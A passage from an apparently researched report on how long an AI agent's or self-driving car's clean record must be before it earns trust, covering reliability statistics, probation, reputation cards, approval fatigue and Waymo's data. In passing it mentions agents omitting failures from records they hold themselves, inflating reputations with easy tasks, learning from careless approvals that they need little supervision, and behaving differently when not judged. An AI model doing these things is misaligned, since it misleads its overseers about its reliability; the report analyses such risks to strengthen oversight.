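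| 200 sessions, an illustration in the Progressive Trust draft | 1.5% | 15 |

A session may contain dozens of actions, so the rows aren't directly comparable. An agent that makes a dangerous mistake once in 100 actions, on average, has a 61% chance of completing 50 without one. A record of 50 actions without a dangerous mistake may be enough to let an agent move appointments, since a clerk can move them back, but it is far too little evidence to let one prescribe unsupervised.

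The window of fifty recent actions is better suited to demotion than to promotion, because it can reveal a sudden decline that a long average would hide. For promotion, the hospital should use everything it knows about the current version. AWS keeps each agent's history, so an operator could also calculate a lower bound from that. The design tests every change to an agent's prompt, settings or tools before the new version goes live, but it doesn't send the changed agent back to probation. The hospital would have to add that rule itself if it wanted each version to earn its own permissions.

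Immediate demotion can also keep an agent on probation most of the time. An agent that fails once in 1,000 actions and performs 200 a day will fail about every five days. If every failure sends it back to probation, the hospital will rarely be able to use it for other work. It makes more sense to demote an agent at once for a dangerous action and to use the lower bound for minor errors.

### Why newcomers have to pay their dues

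Probation also protects against agents that return under a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied online communities where anyone can drop a bad reputation and start again. Suppose a marketplace trusts every newcomer with valuable work. A dishonest vendor can cheat a customer out of £100, abandon the name and come back as a trusted newcomer. If every newcomer must first do £120 worth of unpaid work, cheating no longer pays, but honest newcomers lose the £120 too.

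Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can sustain significantly more cooperation than one in which newcomers must first accept poor treatment from established players. The proof assumes a large number of players who meet at random, stay for a limited time, can change their names and occasionally make mistakes. Distrust of newcomers is therefore reasonable even if most of them are honest. *Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, lists two ways around the problem. Participants can be charged for a name, which shuts out people who can't pay, or they can commit to a single name.

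Under the Progressive Trust draft, an agent whose scores have fallen to 0.3 would return to 0.5 by taking a new identity. It might also recover by staying inactive, since one clause lets low scores drift back up to 0.5 during inactivity, but another forbids any score from rising without new evidence. The draft limits the benefit of a new identity by requiring 20 sessions before it recommends more authority. In Amazon's design, an agent on probation gains nothing by taking a new identity, and any other agent loses its permissions.

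A hospital's IT department knows which of its agents is which. The problem of agents escaping a bad record is more serious in an open market, where a vendor can relaunch a failed agent under a new brand. A customer can reduce this risk by asking which company and underlying model are behind the product, and by giving some weight to their records.

Trust inferred from similar agents works this way, and it also spares an honest company's new agent some of the dues. But it is easy to infer too much. Suppose the hospital has had good experience with similar agents, so it starts a new one at Beta(19, 1), as if the new agent already had 18 successes and no failures. The new agent's lower bound is then 85%, slightly higher than that of an agent with 90 real successes in 100. Evidence from similar agents should therefore let a new agent start with more low-risk work, but not give it permissions that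 others had to earn.

Lygizou and Kalles propose that an agent should carry its own record from one network to the next. When it meets a new customer, it starts from its average performance on the same task for earlier customers, so it does not have to start over each time. But their model assumes honest agents, and an agent that holds the only copy of its record could leave out the failures.

### Separate records for separate work

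*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that an agent can also inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. If an agent has only rescheduled appointments, even a thousand of them, its record doesn't show that it can prescribe medication safely.

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work an agent does. Each card gives more weight to recent tasks and to thoroughly checked ones, so an expert's review counts for more than an automated scan. Agents also put up collateral, which they can lose if they perform badly. A shared blockchain stores proofs of the records, so no single company can quietly delete failures.

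In their example, a customer needs a security audit of a financial program that handles $10 million. Agent α has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, plus 10 security tasks that only automated scanners checked. Agent β has completed 50 debugging tasks with an 88% success rate, plus 30 security audits that experts reviewed, with an 85% success rate. A single overall score would rank α higher, but the cards rank β higher because debugging doesn't count towards security work and β's audits were better checked.

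β is probably the better choice, but about 25 successes in 30 give a lower bound of only around 70%. A comparison can pick the better of two agents when neither is good enough to work alone, so the customer would still want a human expert to review the audit.

Chishti and colleagues present a design without experimental results and list the cold-start problem among its open questions. They suggest that new agents could put up more collateral, work first in a sandbox (an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage) or complete demonstration tasks, but they don't know what balance works best. Collateral also favours rich vendors over careful ones. Separate cards create more cold starts, since α is experienced at debugging but almost new to security.

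### How people extend trust

People often widen an agent's permissions without any formal score. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

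That explanation fits the data, but others are possible. The product asks for approval by default, so some users may just have taken time to change the setting. People who disliked the agent may also have left before their 750th session. In addition, both measures follow the user's experience rather than the record of one version. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of independent work nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45, with no jumps when new models came out, so users apparently carried their trust over from one model to the next.

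Approval prompts are often a weak form of supervision. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of them. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the figures to support its switch to an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

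*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than others, so awareness alone doesn't seem to make people careful. The sample wasn't representative and the answers were self-reported, but the problem is plausible because a command can delete files without leaving any trace in the code.

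These habits also distort the record. In Amazon's design, the rate at which operators reject an agent's actions limits its safety score, so a 30% rejection rate caps the score at 70. If operators approve nearly everything, that limit has almost no effect. Sato's draft treats a human approval within 30 seconds as a sign that the agent asked about something trivial, but the person may just have clicked without reading. *Hedwig* (Shukla, 2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts its own independence to its user's approvals, rejections and corrections. This could spare careful users many interruptions, but a careless user would teach the agent that it needs little supervision. A hospital should therefore have someone independently check a sample of approved actions before counting them as successes.

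The independence that developers gave their agents varied more between developers than between activities. In a hospital, an agent's freedom would then depend on who was on duty, which is a good reason to set permissions centrally. Wu and colleagues also asked developers what would persuade them to grant more independence. Most wanted reliability, but in more than half of the answers, developers asked for agents with firm limits, visible actions or mistakes that people can undo. These features reduce the harm from a failure, so the hospital can safely grant a permission after a shorter record.

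### How AI agents trust each other

Agents increasingly work in teams, where each has to decide how far to rely on the others. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured this with a game. Four agents each solve an arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes if one of them submits the correct combined password. An agent can pay a coin to check another's puzzle. Submitting a wrong password eliminates the agent that did so, and if no agent submits a password, the game eliminates an agent at random. Three of the agents are copies of the model under test, and the fourth follows a script that makes it reliable or unreliable.

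Chen compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games. With a consistently reliable partner, four of the six models made roughly 60% to 85% fewer checks than their memoryless versions. GPT-5.1, for example, made 0.4 checks a game instead of 2.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash still made 5.7, compared with 6.2 without memory. It had the worst results in every scenario, and where the partner made mistakes, 99% of its eliminations happened because nobody submitted a password. Constant checking can therefore worsen results when delay is harmful.

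The models that did trust may have done so too soon. A Claude Opus 4.6 agent cited games 3 to 10 as evidence of a "perfectly reliable" pattern, but eight clean games give a Beta lower bound on reliability of only 72%. The agent also had another reason for confidence, because the puzzles were easy.

After a failure, most models took longer to trust their partner again than they had taken to trust it at first. The timing of failures also mattered. When the partner failed in the first two games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its later checks at that partner's puzzle. When the two failures came in games 1 and 5, the share was 24%, about what an even spread would give. A basic Beta score would be the same in both cases because it ignores the order of events. Considering the order can be sensible, since two failures in a row may mean that something has broken. But the second failure was more recent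 in the spread-out case, which should have been a reason for more caution.

These results come from simple puzzles and only 5 to 10 runs for each condition with memory, so they don't show how the same models would behave in a hospital. But they suggest that the hospital should test an agent's trust in other agents before letting it approve their work. If one agent prepares prescriptions and another checks them, the second could stop checking after a long series of correct prescriptions. The hospital would then lose a safeguard even though neither agent's permissions had changed.

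## When is a record long enough?

How long a record needs to be depends on the claim it has to support. A thousand uses without a failure are good evidence that a hospital's AI agent rarely loses an appointment, but almost no evidence that it never recommends a fatal dose. To work out the length, the hospital has to decide what counts as a failure, how rare that failure must be, how confident it wants to be, and how much future use the claim covers.

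By the rule of three, a clean record must cover about 3/p uses to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. The table also gives the time this takes for two products. For the chatbot, automated graders check a million conversations a day. The hospital's agent completes 200 tasks a day, and staff check every one.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean uses needed | Chatbot | Hospital agent |
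|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 26 seconds | 1.5 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4 minutes | 15 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 43 minutes | 5 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 7 hours | 4 years |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 3 days | 41 years |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | 30 days | 410 years |
| 1 in 100 million | about 300 million | 300 days | 4,100 years |

The chatbot's developer can check for common faults within hours. The hospital would need 41 years to check for rare ones this way, and no vendor keeps a model unchanged that long. If the vendor replaces the model after a month, the agent will have completed about 6,000 tasks, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 2,000.

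Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more uses, while ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many.

The same arithmetic gives the number of replies after which a fault will probably have appeared. Calculator hacking occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, so it had a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 8,500 replies. A fault that occurs once in 10 million replies needs about 30 million replies for the same chance.

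Both figures assume that every failure is noticed. If monitoring catches only a tenth of failures, they rise to 85,000 and 300 million. If it catches a share d, the record needs about 3/(d × p) uses. Few operators know d, but they can estimate it by planting known failures and counting how many their reviewers catch. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only 13.6% of the planted commands. A hospital whose staff caught failures at that rate would need about seven times the exposure in the table.

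### Claims about a limited period

A hospital may not need to know an AI system's failure rate to the nearest millionth. It can instead make a claim about a limited amount of future use, as with Bishop and colleagues' confidence horizon. An insurer could use such a claim to set a premium.

With a uniform prior, the probability that the next m uses will all go well after n clean ones is

(n+1)/(n+m+1).

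If the hospital wants a 90% chance that the next 1,000 prescriptions will contain no overdose, it needs a record of about 9,000 prescriptions without one. For a 99% chance, it needs about 99,000. At 200 prescriptions a day, the hospital can collect the 9,000 in a month and a half.

The uniform prior is convenient, but the hospital may have no grounds for assuming it. A different prior can change the required length of the record by a factor of ten.

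### The 275 million miles

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a self-driving car would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. This distance is 3/p, where p is the human rate of 1.09 × 10^−8 deaths per mile. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover it.

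*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reaches the same conclusion with 69 million miles, provided the assessor starts with a strong belief about the car. The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference, as several earlier calculations did. In this method, an assessor states a few beliefs and accepts the worst conclusion compatible with them.

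In this case, the assessor is 90% confident before any road test that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, which means a failure rate of at most ε = 1.09 × 10^−10. She doesn't say how that 90% is spread over rates up to ε, or how the other 10% is spread over higher rates. Many priors fit what she has said, and the method finds the one that leaves her least confident after the clean miles.

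If the car meets the goal, the worst case is a rate of exactly ε, because such a car is slightly less likely to produce a clean record than a perfect one. If the car misses the goal, the worst case is a rate just above p, because such a car fails the requirement but is more likely to produce a clean record than any other car that fails it. The worst prior therefore puts 90% of the probability on ε and 10% just above p.

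The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 in the car's favour and needs 19 to 1, which is 95%. Each clean mile multiplies the odds by (1−ε)/(1−p), so

9 × [(1−ε)/(1−p)]^n = 19.

For rates this small, the solution is n = ln(19/9)/(p−ε), or 69 million miles. Other starting beliefs give very different answers:

| Initial confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
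| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor with an initial belief of 50% needs almost exactly the mileage Kalra and Paddock calculated, so the saving comes entirely from the initial belief. Raising that belief from 90% to 95% cuts the requirement by 69 million miles, yet few people could explain why they chose one figure over the other.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the belief on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The assessor can then ask how many similarly verified systems turned out to be free of dangerous faults.

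As with the earlier bounds, no amount of clean driving can support a claim stricter than the goal itself.

Less demanding claims require a manageable number of tasks. If the hospital is 90% confident that its agent fails at most once in 10,000 tasks and needs to show that it fails at most once in 1,000, the formula requires 830 failure-free tasks, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three.

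### What a vague prior leaves open

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for assessors who can say a little more about the failure rate. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into bands and gives each band a probability. The method then finds the failure rate within each band at which that probability most weakens the claim.

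In one example, the software has to have about a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. (A demand is one occasion on which the software has to act.) A uniform prior requires 4,602 demands without a failure. Salako and Muhammad then keep only three facts about that prior:

| Failure rate | Probability before testing | Worst place within the band |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
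| Between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | about 1 in 4,200 |

With only these facts, the requirement rises to 46,861 demands. (The last entry in the table comes from putting that number into their solution.)

The uniform prior spreads 99.99% of its probability over failure rates from 1 in 10,000 to certain failure, and a few hundred failure-free demands eliminate most of those rates. The conservative method allows for the possibility that all 99.99% sits at a rate of about 1 in 4,200, and a system with that rate can pass a long test and still be too unreliable. An assessor who uses a uniform prior because she knows nothing is therefore making a substantial assumption, which shortens the test she requires by about 42,000 demands.

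With the uniform prior, 4,602 demands are also enough for a 90% chance of handling the next 500, or an 82% chance for the next 1,000. The conservative requirement rises to 49,322 demands for the first claim and 51,882 for the second, because the worst prior changes with the claim.

For the same reason, an assessor can't find the worst prior for one question and reuse it for another. Suppose the hospital is 90% confident that its agent fails at most once in 10,000 tasks, and the agent completes 100 without a failure. If the question is whether the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the worst prior puts the remaining 10% on a rate just above that. Under the same prior, the risk of failure on the next task is about 1 in 5,500. But the worst prior for that risk puts the 10% on a rate of about 1 in 100, which makes the risk about 1 in 2,000. Zhao and colleagues warn that this kind of mistake always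 makes the result too optimistic.

### When a failure occurs

Real systems fail, and one failure doesn't necessarily ruin a record. To keep the 95% bound at p after one failure, the record must be so long that a system with rate p would have only a 5% chance of failing at most once. Writing x for n × p, the condition is

(1 + x) × e^(−x) = 0.05,

which gives x = 4.74 instead of 3. The extra evidence needed after a failure depends on both the claim and the prior. The last two columns below are Salako and Muhammad's figures for the 46 demands.

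| Failures so far | Total uses for a bound of 1 in 10,000 | Total demands with a uniform prior | Total demands with the conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 5 | 105,100 | 27,734 | 147,800 |
| 9 | 157,100 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

Developers often respond to a failure by repairing the fault and restarting the count. Salako and Muhammad cite Littlewood and Wright, who found it more cautious to keep the old record, count the failure and assume that the repair changed nothing. If the software fails at demand 2,000, a restart needs 4,602 further demands, for a total of 6,602, while Littlewood and Wright's rule needs 9,229 in total.

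That may be too harsh if engineers have good evidence that the repair worked. But a restart gives the developer full credit for an untested repair, which may have introduced another fault.

With the conservative method, a system may be unable to recover from a failure. Under the worst prior, every system in the best band is perfect. A perfect system couldn't have failed, so belief in that band no longer helps. If there are only two bands, the worst case for the other band is a system that almost always fails, so the guaranteed chance of future success is zero, however many successes follow.

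The assessor avoids this by also giving some probability to systems that are good but imperfect. Even then, the highest failure rate the assessor allows for these systems must be below about 1 in 4,600 for the 46 demands, or no record after a failure will ever be long enough. Salako and Muhammad defend this result as a sign that the assessor's stated beliefs were too weak to support the claim.

In driving, a single death can greatly lengthen the record required. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a death rate below 10^−15 per mile, since a tyre or an engine can always fail. This floor makes no difference while the car has caused no deaths. After one death, the worst case for the assessment is that a "good" car would be at the floor, because such a car would almost never have caused a death. By their formula, the number of miles needed to show that the car matches human drivers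 then rises from 69 million to about 1.6 billion.

With a floor of 10^−12, it would be about 920 million miles. An assessor could easily pick either floor without much thought, yet after a death the choice changes the figure by more than 600 million miles.

### What Waymo's record supports

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the longest public record of driverless travel. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, on surface streets in five metropolitan areas. It compares its crashes with police records for human drivers in the same areas and adjusts for where its cars drive most.

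The record easily supports the claim that these cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver on such streets. Waymo had 0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Its figures also imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three crashes over that distance put the rate below about 0.03 per million miles at 95% confidence, which is a seventh of the human rate.

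Waymo published the comparison itself, but outsiders have examined an earlier part of the record. In *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, Jacobs describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) of about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Per million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes serious enough for a police report, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

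The record is less convincing for some individual cities. Waymo had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta and reports a reduction of 100% in each. Multiplying its mileage in each city by the human rate shows how much a zero proves there:

| City | Miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0.004% |
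| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% |

A car no better than a human driver would have had a 15% chance of the same clean record in Atlanta. A short record can also make a system look worse than it is. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, but ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* notes that the sample was small. Waymo now reports that its cars have had 84% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers over 21 million miles in Austin.

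Even with no deaths, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Waymo had added 50 million miles in the previous quarter, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, so it probably passed 275 million in early July. But Clubic reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

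The record also includes a death. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind, fell into the road and died after another car struck him. If that is the only death and it counts, the ordinary 95% bound requires 435 million miles, which Waymo would reach in spring 2027 at its recent pace. The conservative method requires about 1.6 billion. If only deaths caused by a Waymo count, and there have been none, Waymo passed the required 69 million miles long ago.

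A regulator has to decide which crashes to count before looking at the record. Waymo's own comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, which probably makes its driving look worse than it is. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 of Waymo's more serious crashes and found that another vehicle had rear-ended the Waymo in 48 of them.

The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, even if the Waymo played a part in them. Understanding AI describes one case in which a Waymo had stopped in a freeway lane, and an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

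Several other claims go beyond the record. Kalra and Paddock use a national average for the human death rate that includes freeways, while Waymo's comparison excludes them. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that it hardly ever snows where the cars drive and that the comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day. Jacobs points out that average human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so the figures don't show that a Waymo is safer than an attentive driver. The miles were also driven over several years, with many versions of the software.

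Waymo wrote in September 2026 that its data were "unequivocal". That is fair for injuries on city streets, but not yet for deaths.

### Approval when the probability is high enough

An assessor can also fix the requirement and use the evidence so far to decide when to stop testing. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) proposes such a rule for software that lands a simulated aircraft. A landing counts as safe only if position, speed, pitch and contact with the ground are all within limits.

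The software has to land safely at least 95% of the time. The assessor starts from a uniform prior and, after every simulated landing, updates the probability that the software meets this requirement. She approves the software if the probability reaches 95%, rejects it if the probability falls to 5%, and otherwise continues testing. She makes no decision before 30 landings and stops at 100.

Jiang and Yang applied the rule to 12 saved versions of their controllers. It rejected nine, approved one and left two undecided. One undecided version had landed safely about 96% of the time, so it would have passed a simple comparison with the 95% requirement, but the probability that it really met the requirement was only 57%.

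Jiang and Yang report that the approved version landed safely 99% of the time and passed after 74 landings. The figure of 74 is hard to explain, because under the stated rule a version passes after 58 landings with no failure or 92 with one.

The rule and the conservative method can disagree in either direction. Suppose the conservative assessor asks the same question and states only her confidence that the software fails in at most 1% of landings. A uniform prior gives that claim a probability of 1%.

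| Method | Safe landings needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| Jiang and Yang's rule | 58 |
| Conservative method, 1% initial confidence | 183 |
| Conservative method, 90% initial confidence | 19 |

An assessor with no useful prior evidence should be wary of the figure of 58, since it depends on how a uniform prior happens to spread belief. An assessor with strong evidence from design and checking may be able to stop sooner, though Jiang and Yang's minimum of 30 landings would still be a sensible precaution.

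The approval threshold should depend on the cost of a mistake. Let q be the probability that the system meets the requirement, c the cost of releasing a bad system and b the cost of holding back a good one. Releasing it is better when q × b is greater than (1−q) × c, or

q > c/(b+c).

A threshold of 95% is right if releasing a bad system does 19 times as much harm as holding back a good one. If it does 999 times as much harm, the threshold should be 99.9%, and the landing software would need 134 safe landings in a row. A hospital could reasonably use the lower threshold for appointments and the higher one for prescriptions. The acceptable failure rate should also vary with the use, since a 5% chance of a crash is acceptable in a simulator but not in real flight.

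### Why daily checks inflate confidence

Jiang and Yang check the evidence after every landing but leave it to later work to measure how often their rule approves bad software. For software exactly on the border, with a 95% chance of a safe landing, the approval rate can be calculated from the rule. An assessor who checked only once, after 100 landings, would approve it 3.7% of the time. Checking after every landing up to the 100th raises this to 7.8%, because each extra check gives the software another chance to pass during a run of good luck.

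The effect is much larger if the vendor can choose which part of the record to report. Suppose the hospital will accept an agent only if it fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, and the vendor's agent fails exactly that often. The agent has a 5% chance of completing its first 3,000 tasks without a failure. But if the vendor checks every day and waits until it can report "no failures in the last 3,000 tasks", it has a 37% chance of succeeding within 50 days, at 200 tasks a day. If it keeps waiting, it will eventually succeed, on average after about 19,000 tasks and 19 failures.

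A vendor that reports every failure has a milder version of the same problem if it calculates the ordinary 95% bound each day and stops as soon as the bound falls below 1 in 1,000.

| Tasks so far | Chance that the borderline agent has already passed |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5% |
| 4,750 | 7.6% |
| 6,300 | 9.4% |
| 7,760 | 10.8% |

The chance of seeing a good result by luck keeps rising as long as the checks continue. Each day's calculation is correct for someone who planned to look only on that day, but the vendor picked the day because the result was good.

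Some statisticians reply that Bayesian probabilities don't depend on why testing stopped. If a hospital's prior matches how often vendors offer good and bad agents, at least 95% of the agents it approves at a 95% threshold will be good, even if it checks the results every day. But that figure is an average over all the agents the hospital might assess, so it doesn't limit the chance that a particular bad agent will pass. It also fails if the prior is too favourable. A hospital that can't justify its prior needs a limit on the chance of approval that holds for every bad agent.

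### Methods that allow continuous checking

The simplest solution is to set the number of checks in advance and divide the permitted chance of error among them. If the hospital wants at most a 5% chance of approving a bad agent and plans five checks, it can allow 1% at each. A record with no failures then needs about 4,600 tasks instead of 3,000 to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

A hospital that wants to look every day can use a betting method. It starts with an imaginary £1 and bets that the agent is better than required. After each clean task, it multiplies its money by

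(1 − 0.0001)/(1 − 0.001),

a gain of about 0.09%. After each failure, it multiplies its money by 0.0001/0.001, which means losing 90%. The 0.001 is the failure rate the hospital wants to rule out, and the 0.0001 is the rate it hopes the agent has.

The bet is fair if the agent fails in exactly 1 in 1,000 tasks on average, and it loses money on average if the agent fails more often. In either case, a player who starts with £1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. If the chance were higher, a player who stopped at £20 would end up with more than £1 on average, which is impossible in a fair or losing game. The hospital can therefore check its money after every task and approve the agent as soon as the total reaches £20, with at most a 5% chance of ever approving an agent whose failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or higher.

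This freedom costs little while the record is clean, but more after failures:

| Failures | Tasks needed with one planned check | Tasks needed with continuous checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3,330 |
| 1 | 4,740 | 5,880 |
| 2 | 6,290 | 8,440 |

An agent that handles 200 tasks a day passes after 17 days instead of 15 if it has no failures, and each failure delays approval by about 13 days. Each task completed without failure multiplies the hospital's money by the same factor that Zhao and colleagues' assessor applies to her odds after a mile without failure. She starts from a belief about the car, while the hospital starts from £1 whatever it believes about the agent.

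The hoped-for rate still matters, because an agent that fails once in 2,000 tasks meets the requirement but has only about an even chance of ever reaching £20. Each failure loses too much of the money. The hospital can instead put 50p on the original bet and 50p on a second bet with a hoped-for rate of 1 in 2,000. The two bets together are still fair or losing if the agent is bad, so the 5% limit holds. The second bet loses only half its money at each failure, and an agent that fails once in 2,000 tasks would typically pass within about 24,000 tasks, or four months of work. That is a long wait, but it is better than permanently rejecting a good agent.

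The hospital has to fix the bets and the definition of failure before it sees any results. It must also carry its losses forward, because a vendor who can start again with a new £1 after each failure is again just reporting the last 3,000 clean tasks. A new model needs a new bet, however, and each bet has its own chance of error. If a vendor releases ten bad versions in a row, the chance that at least one passes is up to 40%.

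## When does a long clean record mislead?

A hospital can do this arithmetic correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from a clean record. The calculations mostly assume that one failure doesn't affect the next, that somebody notices and correctly records each failure, and that the agent will keep working under the same conditions. They also assume that the agent would behave the same way if nobody were judging it.

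### Failures that come in clusters

Suppose the hospital's agent keeps notes from one task to the next. If it writes down a drug's strength in the wrong unit, it may get every later dose of that drug wrong until someone corrects the note. Its failures then come in runs separated by long clean stretches, and a hospital that tests it during one of those stretches sees a perfect record.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, calculate how much this matters. Their model has two numbers, the long-run failure rate x and the probability λ that another failure follows a failure. For the long-run rate to stay at x, a failure must follow a success with probability (1−λ)x/(1−x). The chance of n clean tasks in a row is therefore

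(1−x) × [1 − (1−λ)x/(1−x)]^(n−1).

If failures are independent, λ equals x and the formula reduces to (1−x)^n. For an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks in the long run, it gives the following.

| Chance that another failure follows a failure | Average number of failures in a row | Chance of 3,000 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1 | 5% |
| 50% | 2 | 22% |
| 90% | 10 | 74% |
| 99% | 100 | 97% |

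The agent has the same overall failure rate in every row. If its failures come in runs of ten on average, a run starts only a tenth as often as a failure would if failures were independent, so 3,000 clean tasks provide about as much evidence as 300 independent ones. In the extreme case, where every failure is followed by another, longer testing doesn't help at all. Salako and Zhao point out that software with a failure rate worse than 1 in 10,000 could then pass any number of tests with a probability of up to 99.99%.

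Even a slight suspicion of clustering that extreme changes the result, though few people would expect it. Suppose the hospital again starts 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 and must show that it is at most 1 in 1,000, but also assigns a 1% probability to clustered failures. In the worst case compatible with these beliefs, that 1% is the probability that the agent misses the requirement and its failures come in one endless run.

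| Clean tasks | Confidence if failures are independent | Confidence with a 1% suspicion of clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| 3,000 | 99.3% | 97.9% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 97.1% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 82% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.4% |

The suspicion makes little difference at first, but after several thousand tasks the clean record begins to lower the hospital's confidence. A good agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks should fail about ten times in 100,000. If the record shows no failures, the hospital should wonder whether the tasks were unusually easy or the checkers missed failures. Salako and Zhao also suggest these two explanations.

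The fall to 0.4% is a worst case and depends on assuming that even a good agent sometimes fails. A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), shows that confidence keeps rising if the software might have no faults. If the hospital had started out 90% confident that the agent was faultless, its confidence would rise towards a limit of 98.9%. The limit exists because a clean record can't distinguish a faultless agent from one whose run of failures hasn't started.

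The same paper compares the upper bounds after 100,000 tests without a failure, for software that can't be perfect. If the tests are independent, the 99% bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 21,000. If the assessor starts with a suspicion of clustering of just 0.35%, it is 1 in 10. (The paper describes the gap as four orders of magnitude, but these figures differ by a factor of about 2,100.)

A few failures can help an assessor become confident in an agent. If the agent fails once and then works correctly for a long time, she has evidence that its failures don't come in one endless run. Salako and Zhao find that her confidence can then eventually approach certainty, although this takes many more clean uses, and still more if the failures occurred back to back.

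Independence is most plausible when the system starts afresh each time. A chatbot without memory nearly does this with each new conversation, but one mistake can affect every later reply in the same conversation, so the hospital should count conversations rather than replies. For an agent with memory, the hospital should spread its checks over several months, different wards and fresh copies of the agent, since 3,000 tasks from one week may all fall within the same error-free period.

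### Failures that the record leaves out

A record can also mislead when it combines different kinds of failure, such as the false alarms and missed dangers of the self-driving car's safety monitor. In August 2026, Salako and Muhammad calculated how much difference this makes. In their calculation, an assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor fails at most about once in 9 billion decisions, and believes that neither kind of failure can be rarer than once in 10^15 decisions.

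While the record is clean, it doesn't matter whether the log distinguishes the two kinds of failure. But suppose the monitor fails for the first time after about 900 billion decisions. An assessor who knows which kind of failure it was needs about 10 trillion more clean decisions to regain 95% confidence, while one who knows only that a failure occurred would calculate that she needs about a thousandth as many.

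An assessor who knows which kind of failure occurred needs more evidence than one who knows only the total, because the two calculations allow for different worst cases. With a single failure rate, a good monitor could be so reliable that any failure is surprising, or just good enough that a long clean stretch is surprising, but not both. With a separate rate for each kind of failure, a good monitor might almost never miss a danger but raise false alarms as often as the assessor's beliefs allow. One missed danger and billions of decisions without a false alarm would both be surprising from such a monitor, so the record is stronger evidence that the monitor isn't good. The calculation based only on the total leaves out this case, so it can be too optimistic even though it looks cautious.

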